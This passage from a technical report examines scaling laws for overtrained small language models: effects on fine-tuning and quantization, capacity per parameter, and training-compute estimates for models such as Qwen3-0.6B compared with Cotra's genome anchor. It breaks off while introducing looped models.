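In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters to test whether scaling laws still hold for overtrained models. They used three collections of web text and 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They found good training settings by searching over 435 small models, all close to compute-optimal, and kept those settings for the overtrained models.

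A version of the loss formula fitted to only five small runs predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens to within 0.7 percent. Four of the small runs had 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth, a model with 11 million parameters, had 320. Together the five took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/300 of the compute used to train the larger model.

A lower loss matters to users only if the model also does better at tasks. Gadre and colleagues therefore used a second formula to turn loss into an average error rate:

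average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the results of trained models. The average covers 17 tests on which a model with 154 million parameters could score at least 10 percentage points better than guessing. This step added a sixth run, with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the total compute to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Predicted model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Relative error in predicted loss | Relative error in predicted average task error |
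|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 900 billion | 640 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 138 billion | 20 | 0.7% | 0.05% |

The 0.05 percent error is partly luck. Without the sixth run, the error for the same model rose to more than 10 percent. Predictions were also much worse for single tests than for the average. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, the prediction for the larger model was off by 26 percent with one training collection and by about 80 percent with the other two.

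### Why the lines are parallel

These predictions work because overtraining raises the loss above the floor E by about the same factor at every scale. When Gadre and colleagues plotted that excess loss against training compute on logarithmic scales, with a separate line for each ratio of tokens to parameters, the lines were straight and nearly parallel.

The loss formula explains why the lines have the same slope. If a developer gets ten times as much compute and keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters the same, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of about 3.2. The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the size term and the data term shrink by nearly the same factor. With an exponent of 0.36, which lies between the two values in the 2024 refit, the loss above the floor falls by about a third at both 20 and 640 tokens per parameter.

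The ratio only determines how high each line sits. With M for the number of tokens per parameter and η for half the exponent, the formula becomes

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

The first term in the brackets comes from the model's limited size and grows with M, while the second comes from the limited amount of text and shrinks with M. Their sum is lowest at the compute-optimal ratio and rises slowly on either side, which is why Gadre and colleagues found that ratios of 10, 40 and 80 were also roughly compute-optimal.

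With η = 0.18, a model with 640 tokens per parameter has about 20 percent more loss above the floor than a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute. At 60,000 tokens per parameter, it has about 2.2 times as much as the compute-optimal model. The small model can still be improving, because these figures only compare it with a larger one.

The experiments can't show how much a genome-sized model gains from its last few trillion tokens. An error of 0.7 percent in a loss of about 2.5 is almost 0.02, which is more than twice the gain the refitted formula predicts for Qwen3-0.6B from the second half of its training text.

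Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about three times as many tokens per parameter as Gadre and colleagues ever used. In its 2024 announcement, Meta reported that the model kept improving "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning that each doubling of the text gave roughly the same gain. The refitted formula instead predicts that the gains shrink. Doubling from 200 to 400 billion tokens should lower the loss of a model this size by 0.034, and doubling from 7.5 to 15 trillion by only 0.009. Meta published no figures with its statement and did not say whether it meant loss or test scores. The statement is good evidence that the model was still improving at 15 trillion tokens, but not of how fast it was improving.

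### Longer training can make fine-tuning worse

Before release, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on instructions and answers. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that more pretraining, the main training on general text, can make the fine-tuned model worse.

Springer and colleagues studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed it, had released copies saved at many points during training, up to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers fine-tuned these copies on a set of conversations, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining did better on every test. After fine-tuning, the copy with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower than the one with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following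 instructions, and about 2 percent lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it did about as well as the copy with 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no improvement after fine-tuning.

The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so a larger model could still decline later in training.

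Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call progressive sensitivity. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The same noise raised the loss more in models that had trained on more text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. At first, extra pretraining improves the model faster than it increases this damage, so the loss after adding noise still falls. Later the damage grows faster than the improvement, and the loss after adding noise rises. This happens sooner with larger noise.

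They also analyzed a simple linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also gives the noise one more feature to distort, which adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. The net change is

σ × (2dγ² − σ)

Learning strong features therefore helps the network, but learning any feature weaker than 2dγ² makes it perform worse once the noise is added. The network learns the weakest features last, and long training eventually reaches them.

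A developer can limit the damage by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, which changes the parameters less, but the model may then learn too little of the new task. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-million-parameter model on six tasks, using the best learning rate for each. Longer pretraining still eventually raised the loss on general text for four of the tasks, and made the model worse at the new task itself for two.

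### The role of the learning rate

The later saved copies of OLMo-1B were trained on more tokens, but they also had a lower learning rate, because all the copies come from a single run in which the rate fell steadily. Springer and colleagues acknowledged this problem.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate causes much of the sensitivity. A high rate keeps training out of narrow valleys in the loss, because each update would overshoot them. As the rate falls, the model can settle in a narrower, sharper valley, where the same change in the parameters raises the loss more. For simple forms of training, the limit on sharpness is 2 divided by the learning rate, so a rate ten times lower allows a valley ten times sharper.

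Among the models examined, SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus are especially useful here because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the training and lowered it only near the end. The estimated sharpness of both models stayed flat through trillions of tokens at the constant rate, then rose steeply when the rate was lowered. In SmolLM3, the loss of general ability from fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

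Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not strictly prove the cause. The learning rate may also be only part of the explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens, although the longer runs also spent more updates at low rates. If Rofin and colleagues are largely right, developers can avoid much of the problem by fine-tuning at a lower rate or shortening the final phase of pretraining.

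Overtraining may still be worthwhile on balance, since the small models that Roberts and colleagues overtrained kept their lead over larger compute-optimal ones after fine-tuning. The size of the lead depended on the fine-tuning method. On SciQ, the overtrained models' success rate was almost double that of the larger models after ordinary fine-tuning, but the rates were closer, at 66.8 and 57.6 percent, when they trained the models only on the answers and not on the wording of the questions.

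This result is consistent with the decline in OLMo-1B. Springer and colleagues tested whether a model of fixed size would have been better with less training, while Roberts and colleagues tested whether a smaller model was the better choice for a fixed amount of compute. A small overtrained model can beat a large one and still be slightly worse than it would have been with less text.

At 2,500 tokens per parameter, a model with 750 million parameters would train on about 1.9 trillion tokens. Several recent models near this size were trained on 9 to 36 trillion. Some of that text may have made them harder to fine-tune, but the performance losses in OLMo-1B were only a few percent. Checking whether it did would require copies of each model saved throughout training, and many developers release only the final model.

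### Storing parameters with fewer bits

Quantization compresses a model for a phone by rounding each parameter to a less precise number, usually from 16 bits to four. This shrinks a model with 750 million parameters from 1.5 GB to about 375 MB, but it also shifts every parameter slightly, much like the noise in the sensitivity experiments.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that overtrained models suffer more from this rounding. They carried out 465 training runs, mostly with models of 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The added loss from rounding followed

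added loss = c × (D^x / N^y) × e^(−P/z)

where P is the number of bits per parameter after rounding and c, x, y and z are fitted constants. The exponents x and y were similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. In the most overtrained models, at low enough precision, additional text made the rounded model worse even though it improved the original. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model packs more information into its parameters as it trains on more text, so that the same rounding destroys more of it.

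*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized models. The paper extrapolates the trend to models trained on 100 trillion tokens and questions whether very low precision will remain useful for them. However, some of its main data stop at 300 billion tokens, less than 1/300 of that amount.

Later tests on real training runs were more encouraging. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) quantized hundreds of saved copies of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from four-bit rounding rose quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens, and rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues later found the same pattern for fine-tuning.

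They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate at several different points. The damage was about the same after each reduction, even though the amount of text differed by a factor of about eight. When they repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues but kept the learning rate constant for longer, the damage grew more slowly with the amount of text in one small model and hardly grew in another. Averaging the parameters of several training runs reduced the damage further.

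SmolLM3 had more than 3,000 tokens per parameter by the end of its constant phase, over three times the highest ratio that Kumar and colleagues tested. Its results are therefore better evidence about today's small models than the original experiments are. They suggest that a genome-sized model can train on trillions of tokens and still run at four bits, provided that its developer takes the rounding into account when choosing the learning rate. If rounding still does too much damage, the developer can simulate it during training so that the parameters adapt to it.

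### Very narrow models can get worse during pretraining

Some small models get worse late in training, even without fine-tuning or rounding. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, examined Pythia, a family of open models all trained on 300 billion tokens. In the models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell for most of training and then rose, even on text from the training collection. The researchers call this saturation.

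The final version of the 160-million-parameter model answered 73.4 percent of the SciQ questions correctly, compared with 79.6 percent for its best earlier version. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 40.3 to 38 percent. The final loss of the affected models was on average 8 percent higher than predicted by a scaling law fitted to the larger Pythia models.

Godey and colleagues trace the problem to the model's last layer. The model summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a table to get a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A model with a width of 768 can vary those scores in only 768 independent ways, too few to describe everything that could come next in every context.

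To test how much width a model needs, researchers replaced the last layer of larger, already trained models with one limited to fewer independent directions, and trained only that layer. Predictions became noticeably worse below about 1,000 directions, whatever the size of the model. In the small Pythia models, the last layer used its directions more and more evenly early in training. Then one direction abruptly became dominant, around when the loss began to rise.

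Genome-sized models are close to this limit. Qwen3-0.6B has a width of 1,024, the same as the largest Pythia model that saturated, and Llama 3.2 1B has a width of 2,048. But narrow models do not always saturate this early. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model declined before it reached 1,900 tokens per parameter, while the 150-million-parameter model that Sardana and colleagues trained was still improving at 10,000, so other differences in how the models were built and trained must matter too.

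### A peak near 22,000 tokens per parameter

Banaxi's *Extreme Overtraining in Tiny Language Models*, a post on Hugging Face's blog, describes a 2026 experiment in training a model with 0.9 million parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. That is about 220,000 tokens per parameter, well beyond the ratios of today's commercial models.

The model's combined score on a set of tests peaked at 4.55 after 20 billion tokens, or about 22,000 per parameter. By 180 billion tokens it had fallen 27 percent to 3.31, and results on most of the individual tests had also worsened. Banaxi trained a model of the same design on 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal amount, and it did hardly better than guessing. For a model this small, the best score came from about a thousand times as much text.

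The figure of 22,000 may not apply directly to larger models. It comes from one training run, and at such low scores a few more or fewer correct answers have a large effect. According to the model card for Banaxi-Tech's *pico-5*, the share of synthetic text in the training data was also due to rise from 20 to 40 percent after 100 billion tokens. That change came too late to explain the peak at 20 billion, but it may have contributed to the later decline.

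The tokens are also unusually short. The model's vocabulary has only 384 tokens, so most are probably single characters or little more. If an ordinary token holds about four characters, the peak came after about as much text as 5,500 ordinary tokens per parameter.

The table converts several of these results to a model with 750 million parameters by keeping the number of tokens per parameter the same.

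| Observation | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Tokens for 750 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia model worse than its earlier versions | 160 million | 1,900 | 1.4 trillion |
| OLMo-1B worse after fine-tuning | 1 billion | 2,500 | 1.9 trillion |
| Smallest model of Sardana and colleagues still improving | 150 million | 10,000 | 7.5 trillion |
| Banaxi's model at its best | 0.9 million | 22,000 | 17 trillion |

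No single ratio marks the point where the gains stop. Qwen3-0.6B is past all four ratios, and these experiments can't show whether less text would have made it better. The loss formula suggests that its last 10 trillion tokens made little difference either way, because the model was already so close to the lowest loss possible for its size.

### How much a parameter can hold

The gains from extra tokens are limited because a fixed number of parameters can store only so much. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this capacity by training models on biographies of invented people. Since they had generated the facts, they could calculate exactly how many bits of information a model had learned. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter, and the models reached it only after seeing each fact around 1,000 times. After 100 times, they had stored about half as much. Rounding the parameters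 to eight bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to four reduced the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

In 2025, John Morris and colleagues measured how much language models can memorize by training them on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The models had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision in training raised that capacity only slightly.

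At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 0.6 billion parameters can hold about 2.2 billion bits. With a loss of 2.67, each token holds on average about 3.9 bits that the model could not predict, so even the compute-optimal 12 billion tokens hold about 46 billion such bits, more than 20 times the model's capacity. A model this size therefore runs out of capacity to memorize its training text long before it reaches 20 tokens per parameter.

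More text can still improve what the model stores. Morris and colleagues found that once the training text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. Longer training also repeats rare facts more often. A fact that appears once in every 36 billion tokens would probably not appear at all in 12 billion tokens. In 36 trillion, it would appear about 1,000 times, which is enough for a model to store it fully by Allen-Zhu and Li's measure.

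These measurements are also relevant to Cotra's assumption of one parameter per byte of DNA. A byte is 8 bits, but a parameter seems to hold only 2 to 3.6. A model with 750 million parameters could store 1.5 to 2.7 billion bits, compared with 6 billion in the genome. Storing the whole genome would take about 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. In Cotra's formula, this larger count would raise the amount of data, and therefore the training compute, by a factor of two to three. That change is small compared with the factor of a thousand in either direction that Cotra allowed for the parameter count. The correct parameter count could also be lower, because only part of the genome is relevant to the brain.

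## The training compute of genome-sized language models beside the anchor's figure

Qwen3-0.6B has slightly fewer parameters than the human genome has bytes, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this took

6 × (6 × 10⁸) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training the same model on the compute-optimal 12 billion tokens would have taken about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so overtraining increased the compute 3,000 times. The actual run still used about ten orders of magnitude less compute than the genome anchor's published median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

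### Training compute by model

The table repeats the calculation for other small models. The last column gives the size of the model that the same compute could have trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below the anchor's median | Compute-optimal size for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 12.4 | 3 billion |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.3 × 10²² | 10.8 | 21 billion |
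| LFM2.5-350M | 5.9 × 10²² | 10.7 | 22 billion |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10²³ | 10.4 | 33 billion |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 2.0 × 10²³ | 10.2 | 40 billion |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9.9 | 55 billion |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 9.6 | 77 billion |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 9.5 | 85 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 | 120 billion |

BLOOM-560M and Qwen3-0.6B are almost the same size, but Qwen3-0.6B, the newer model, took 110 times as much compute to train. Three years of growth in training data closed two of the 12.4 orders of magnitude between BLOOM-560M and the anchor's figure.

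These are substantial training runs. Qwen3-0.6B took slightly more compute than Cotra estimated for AlphaStar, the most expensive run of 2019. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) defined large-scale models as those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and could confirm only 81 of them worldwide. Qwen3-0.6B meets that definition, though it is small enough to run on a phone.

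The training cost is modest by industry standards. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of Chinese training runs by assuming that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, Qwen3-0.6B needed 100,000 to 240,000 chip-hours, which would cost $160,000 to $730,000.

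### Checking the totals

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, describes two main ways to estimate training compute. One is to count operations, as in the formula. The other is to multiply chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the run achieved, typically 30 to 50 percent. Epoch AI prefers counting because developers often don't report that share, so estimators have to guess it.

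Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* also gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B, but that figure comes from the same formula, so the match confirms only the inputs. Developers' own totals and chip-hours are better tests of the estimate.

| Model | By the formula (FLOP) | Other estimate (FLOP) | Source of the other estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 3.7 × 10²³ | about 4 × 10²³ | Developer's total |
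| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²³ | Developer's total |
| OPT-175B | 3.2 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²³ | Developer's total |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ | Chip-hours, at 40 percent of peak speed |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | Chip-hours, at about 40 percent of peak speed |

The two estimates mostly agree to within 40 percent, and the formula usually gives the lower figure. The exception is Llama 3 8B, for which Meta reported 1.3 million chip-hours. Epoch AI was not confident that the chips ran as fast as the estimate based on those hours assumes. If the formula is right, the chips averaged only about 16 percent of their peak speed, which is unusually slow.

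Attention explains part of the formula's shortfall, and it matters more in a small model than in a large one. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, each with 16 attention heads that work on 128 numbers at a time. In a passage of 4,096 tokens, a token has on average about 2,048 earlier ones to attend to. Each head spends about 512 FLOP on each of them, so the extra work per token is

28 × 16 × 2,048 × 512 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁸ FLOP.

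The rest of the forward pass takes 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP, so attention adds about 40 percent. Including it would raise the total for Qwen3-0.6B to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula should use all 0.6 billion parameters listed on Qwen's model card, including those in the table that turns tokens into numbers. The model uses that table again in its last layer to score all 151,669 possible next tokens, which takes a multiplication and an addition for every number in the table. Counting only the 0.44 billion parameters outside the table would lower the total to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP.

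Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it is 90 percent sure that the true value lies within a factor of three of the estimate. All the disagreements above fit within that range. A factor of three is about half an order of magnitude, so errors of this size hardly affect a gap of ten orders of magnitude.

### What the same compute can do in a larger model

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so

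compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N².

Setting this equal to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP gives N ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰. With the compute it used for Qwen3-0.6B, Alibaba could therefore have trained a model with 33 billion parameters on about 660 billion tokens.

Epoch AI's records include some larger models whose training used similar amounts of compute. Google trained UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest BLOOM model and Qwen3-1.7B each used 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, but BLOOM had about 100 times as many parameters and was trained on roughly a hundredth as many tokens.

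Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives some idea of how model size and training text traded off in practice. It pairs each of five new models with a larger one from the previous generation, Qwen2.5, that performed about as well. The report doesn't give the compute for these pairs, but it can be calculated with the formula, assuming that every Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens.

| Qwen3 model | Compute (FLOP) | Comparable Qwen2.5 model | Compute (FLOP) |
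|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3B | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| 4B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 7B | 8.2 × 10²³ |
| 8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 14B | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 14B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 32B | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 72B | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |

In every pair, the newer model has about half as many parameters and twice as many training tokens, so the compute differs by less than 20 percent. With text of equal quality, the smaller models should have done slightly worse. The refitted loss formula predicts a loss about 0.05 higher for the 1.7-billion-parameter model than for its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. Better text and changes in design presumably made up the difference. The comparison includes no model smaller than 1.7 billion parameters. Qwen3-0.6B would probably compare less well, because it is closer to the lowest loss possible for its size.

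### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only a model's main training run. It omits the compute used for fine-tuning, for any teacher models or models that generated its training text, and for all earlier experiments.

Fine-tuning usually adds little to the total training compute. LG AI Research, the developer of the EXAONE models, reported using 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to turn a model with 7.8 billion parameters into one that reasons step by step. The main training run had used about 250 times as much, 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. LG's method relied on worked examples and on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning can take much more compute, because the model must write many answers before each update. If it took as much as the main training run, the total would double, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude.

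Counting the compute used to train teacher models can add far more to a small model's total. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes that Flash therefore implicitly includes Pro's training compute. Alibaba used its largest Qwen3 models to teach the small ones to reason. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the 235-billion-parameter model, which uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, took about 4.8 × 10²⁴. Together, the two took 90 times as much compute as Qwen3-0.6B.

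Whether to count all of this compute depends on the question. Alibaba wanted the large models anyway, so using them to teach a small one took little extra compute. Someone who wanted only the small model and had no teacher available would also need the compute to train a teacher.

Synthetic text raises the same problem. Alibaba's earlier models wrote trillions of the training tokens, and writing takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Even if a model with 72 billion parameters had written all 36 trillion, this would have taken

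2 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or 40 times the compute for Qwen3-0.6B. The true amount must be much smaller, since much of the text came from web pages and PDFs, and all eight Qwen3 models shared it.

Experiments and failed runs are harder to estimate because companies rarely disclose them. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs.

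| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Total spending was thus four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The ratio for FLOP is probably lower, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a long final run. The figures are also very uncertain, and MiniMax's share, for example, depends heavily on a guess about one video model. None of the figures are for Alibaba, but it also ran many experiments on small models to choose its training text and settings.

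A deliberate overestimate of Qwen3-0.6B's training compute puts an upper limit on the effect of all these omissions. It includes the compute for the main training runs of the entire Qwen3 family, for generating all 36 trillion tokens, and for training the 72-billion-parameter model that supposedly wrote them.

| Item | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Main training of all eight Qwen3 models | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
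| Writing 36 trillion tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training that model | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Total, multiplied by ten for experiments and failed runs | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

This is about 2,400 times the formula's figure for Qwen3-0.6B, but still seven orders of magnitude below the anchor's median. Cotra's formula also has no terms for teacher models, synthetic text or experiments, so the main training run is the closest match to what it estimates.

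### Splitting the gap factor by factor

Comparing the anchor's factors one at a time with the corresponding figures for Qwen3-0.6B shows where the gap comes from.

The comparison uses the product of Cotra's central values, about 3.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP before rounding, because the published median is not a simple product. This figure is 11.4 orders of magnitude above the compute used to train Qwen3-0.6B. The gap between that model's training compute and the published median is one order of magnitude smaller.

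The comparison also needs a reading speed. Cotra gives about 2.5 words per second for conversation and 4 for reading. A rate of 4 tokens per second, or 3 words per second, falls between the two.

Qwen3-0.6B needs 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token, so a subjective second of four tokens takes 2 × (6 × 10⁸) × 4 = 4.8 × 10⁹ FLOP. The anchor assumes 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is 2.1 million times as much (6.3 orders of magnitude). The language model uses less because it does only a few operations with each parameter.

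**Effective horizon length.** In next-token training, each prediction can be scored against the next token, so the horizon is about one token, or a quarter of a subjective second. The anchor's central value is 1.7 × 10⁸ subjective seconds, because Cotra assumed that the model must learn skills that take years to test. The language model's horizon is 8.8 orders of magnitude shorter.

The anchor requires 21 billion data points. Alibaba trained its language model on 36 trillion tokens, about 1,700 times as many (3.2 orders of magnitude).

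**Backward pass.** The anchor's formula leaves this out, and including it adds a factor of three, or 0.5 orders of magnitude.

Adding these up gives −6.3 − 8.8 + 3.2 + 0.5 = −11.4, which is the whole gap. The table repeats this calculation for three other cases.

| Orders of magnitude relative to the anchor | 0.6 billion parameters, compute-optimal | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
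| Computation per subjective second | −6.3 | −6.3 | −5.2 | −5.2 |
| Effective horizon length | −8.8 | −8.8 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| Number of data points | −0.3 | +3.2 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Backward pass | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −14.9 | −11.4 | −10.7 | −10.3 |

Overtraining narrowed the gap for a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 14.9 orders of magnitude to 11.4. It could do no more because the model is so far below the anchor in computation per subjective second and horizon length, and extra text changes neither. The gap did not come from a shortage of data points, since even the compute-optimal run had more than half as many as the formula requires.

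The reading speed doesn't affect the total. At 8 tokens per second, the model would do twice as much computation per subjective second, but each token would last half as long.

It would be unrealistic to close the gap only by training on more text. To reach even the published median, Qwen3-0.6B would have to train on about 8 × 10²³ tokens, 23 billion times as many as Alibaba used. According to the refitted loss formula, the extra text would lower the model's loss by at most 0.023.

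The split depends partly on what counts as a data point. Measured by total experience, the small model is far behind the anchor. At 4 tokens per second, reading 36 trillion tokens would take about 285,000 years, compared with almost 120 billion years of experience for the anchor.

Cotra's preferred reading of the anchor, in which a very large ordinary network trains mostly on short tasks, also divides the gap differently. That network needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, with an average horizon of about an hour and a half. Qwen3-0.6B's horizon is 4.4 orders of magnitude shorter than this, instead of 8.8, but its 36 trillion training tokens are also 1.3 orders fewer than the data points the larger network needs. The difference in computation per subjective second is still 6.3 orders, and the total gap is still 11.4.

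None of this shows that the anchor's estimate is too high. Qwen3-0.6B is not a transformative model, so its low training compute is not evidence that a transformative model would take little compute to train.

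## Computation per parameter in language models and in the anchor's model

Qwen3-0.6B has almost as many parameters as the genome anchor assumes, but it does about two million times less computation per subjective second. Dividing computation by parameters gives a ratio that makes different designs comparable. For the anchor's central values, it is

10¹⁶ / (7.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁷ FLOP per parameter per subjective second.

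An ordinary language model performs 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 8 FLOP per parameter each subjective second at four tokens per subjective second. To reach 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, a model with 0.6 billion parameters would have to process about 8 million tokens in that second, which would take a person 24 days to read at four tokens per second.

A ratio of 8 is normal for a neural network. Cotra expected 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass through a network, and 0.1 to 10 passes per second. She based the number of passes on how often synapses fire (0.1 to 2 times a second), how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react (in about a quarter of a second). Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. The genome anchor's ratio is 13,000 times the top of that range. A small language model therefore resembles the anchor's model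 in parameter count but in little else, at least on the literal reading, in which relatively few parameters produce a brain-sized computation.

Attention raises the ratio of computation to parameters, because comparing tokens with each other takes arithmetic but no extra parameters. At the end of a passage of 32,768 tokens, it raises Qwen3-0.6B's ratio from 8 to nearly 60. Larger increases require a different design or a different way of using the model.

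### Looped language models

The simplest way to get more computation out of a parameter is to reuse it. A looped model passes the text through a block of layers, then feeds the output back into the same block, so each pass can build on the previous one.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn has eight layers and repeats the middle four an average of 32 times in training. With 32 repeats, a token goes through 132 layers and takes about as much computation as in an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Huginn therefore uses about 114 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, or 14 times the usual figure.

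The loops help with reasoning. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 9 to 10 percent of grade school math problems, while a twin that used each layer once solved about 2 percent. The relative difference was smaller on science questions that mostly test recall (80.6 against 73.2 percent). The twin also used far less compute. On most general tests, the finished Huginn did about as well as an early ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, which needs a seventh of the computation per token. Huginn had trained on less text than that model.

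The benefit of more loops also levels off. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), reports that Huginn scored 58.5 percent on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag with 8 loops, 64.7 percent with 16 and 65.2 percent with 32. Each doubling almost halved the model's writing speed.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ouro models, which repeat all their layers four times, for a ratio of about 32. The 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 82.4 percent on a set of competition math problems, while Qwen3-4B scored 59.6 percent. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, the Ouro model scored 67.4 percent and Qwen3-4B scored 73.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so looping seems to help a model use its knowledge rather than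 store more of it.

The smaller Ouro model took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, counting every loop. Qwen3-1.7B took nearly the same amount but did worse on both tests. The totals are close because Ouro's loops use more computation per token, but it trained on 7.7 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. Ouro's training text also included many high-quality math problems with solutions, which may explain part of its lead.

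Running such a model still takes a lot of computation. According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), the Ouro model with 2.6 billion parameters needs 2.63 times as much computation per token as Qwen3-4B. After reinforcement learning, Ouro solved 26.7 percent of the problems in a 2026 math competition, compared with 3.3 percent for Qwen3-4B.

### What a loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much a repeated block contributes compared with new layers. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops and fitted a modified loss formula:

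L = E + A/(N₁ + r^φ × N₂)^α + B/D^β

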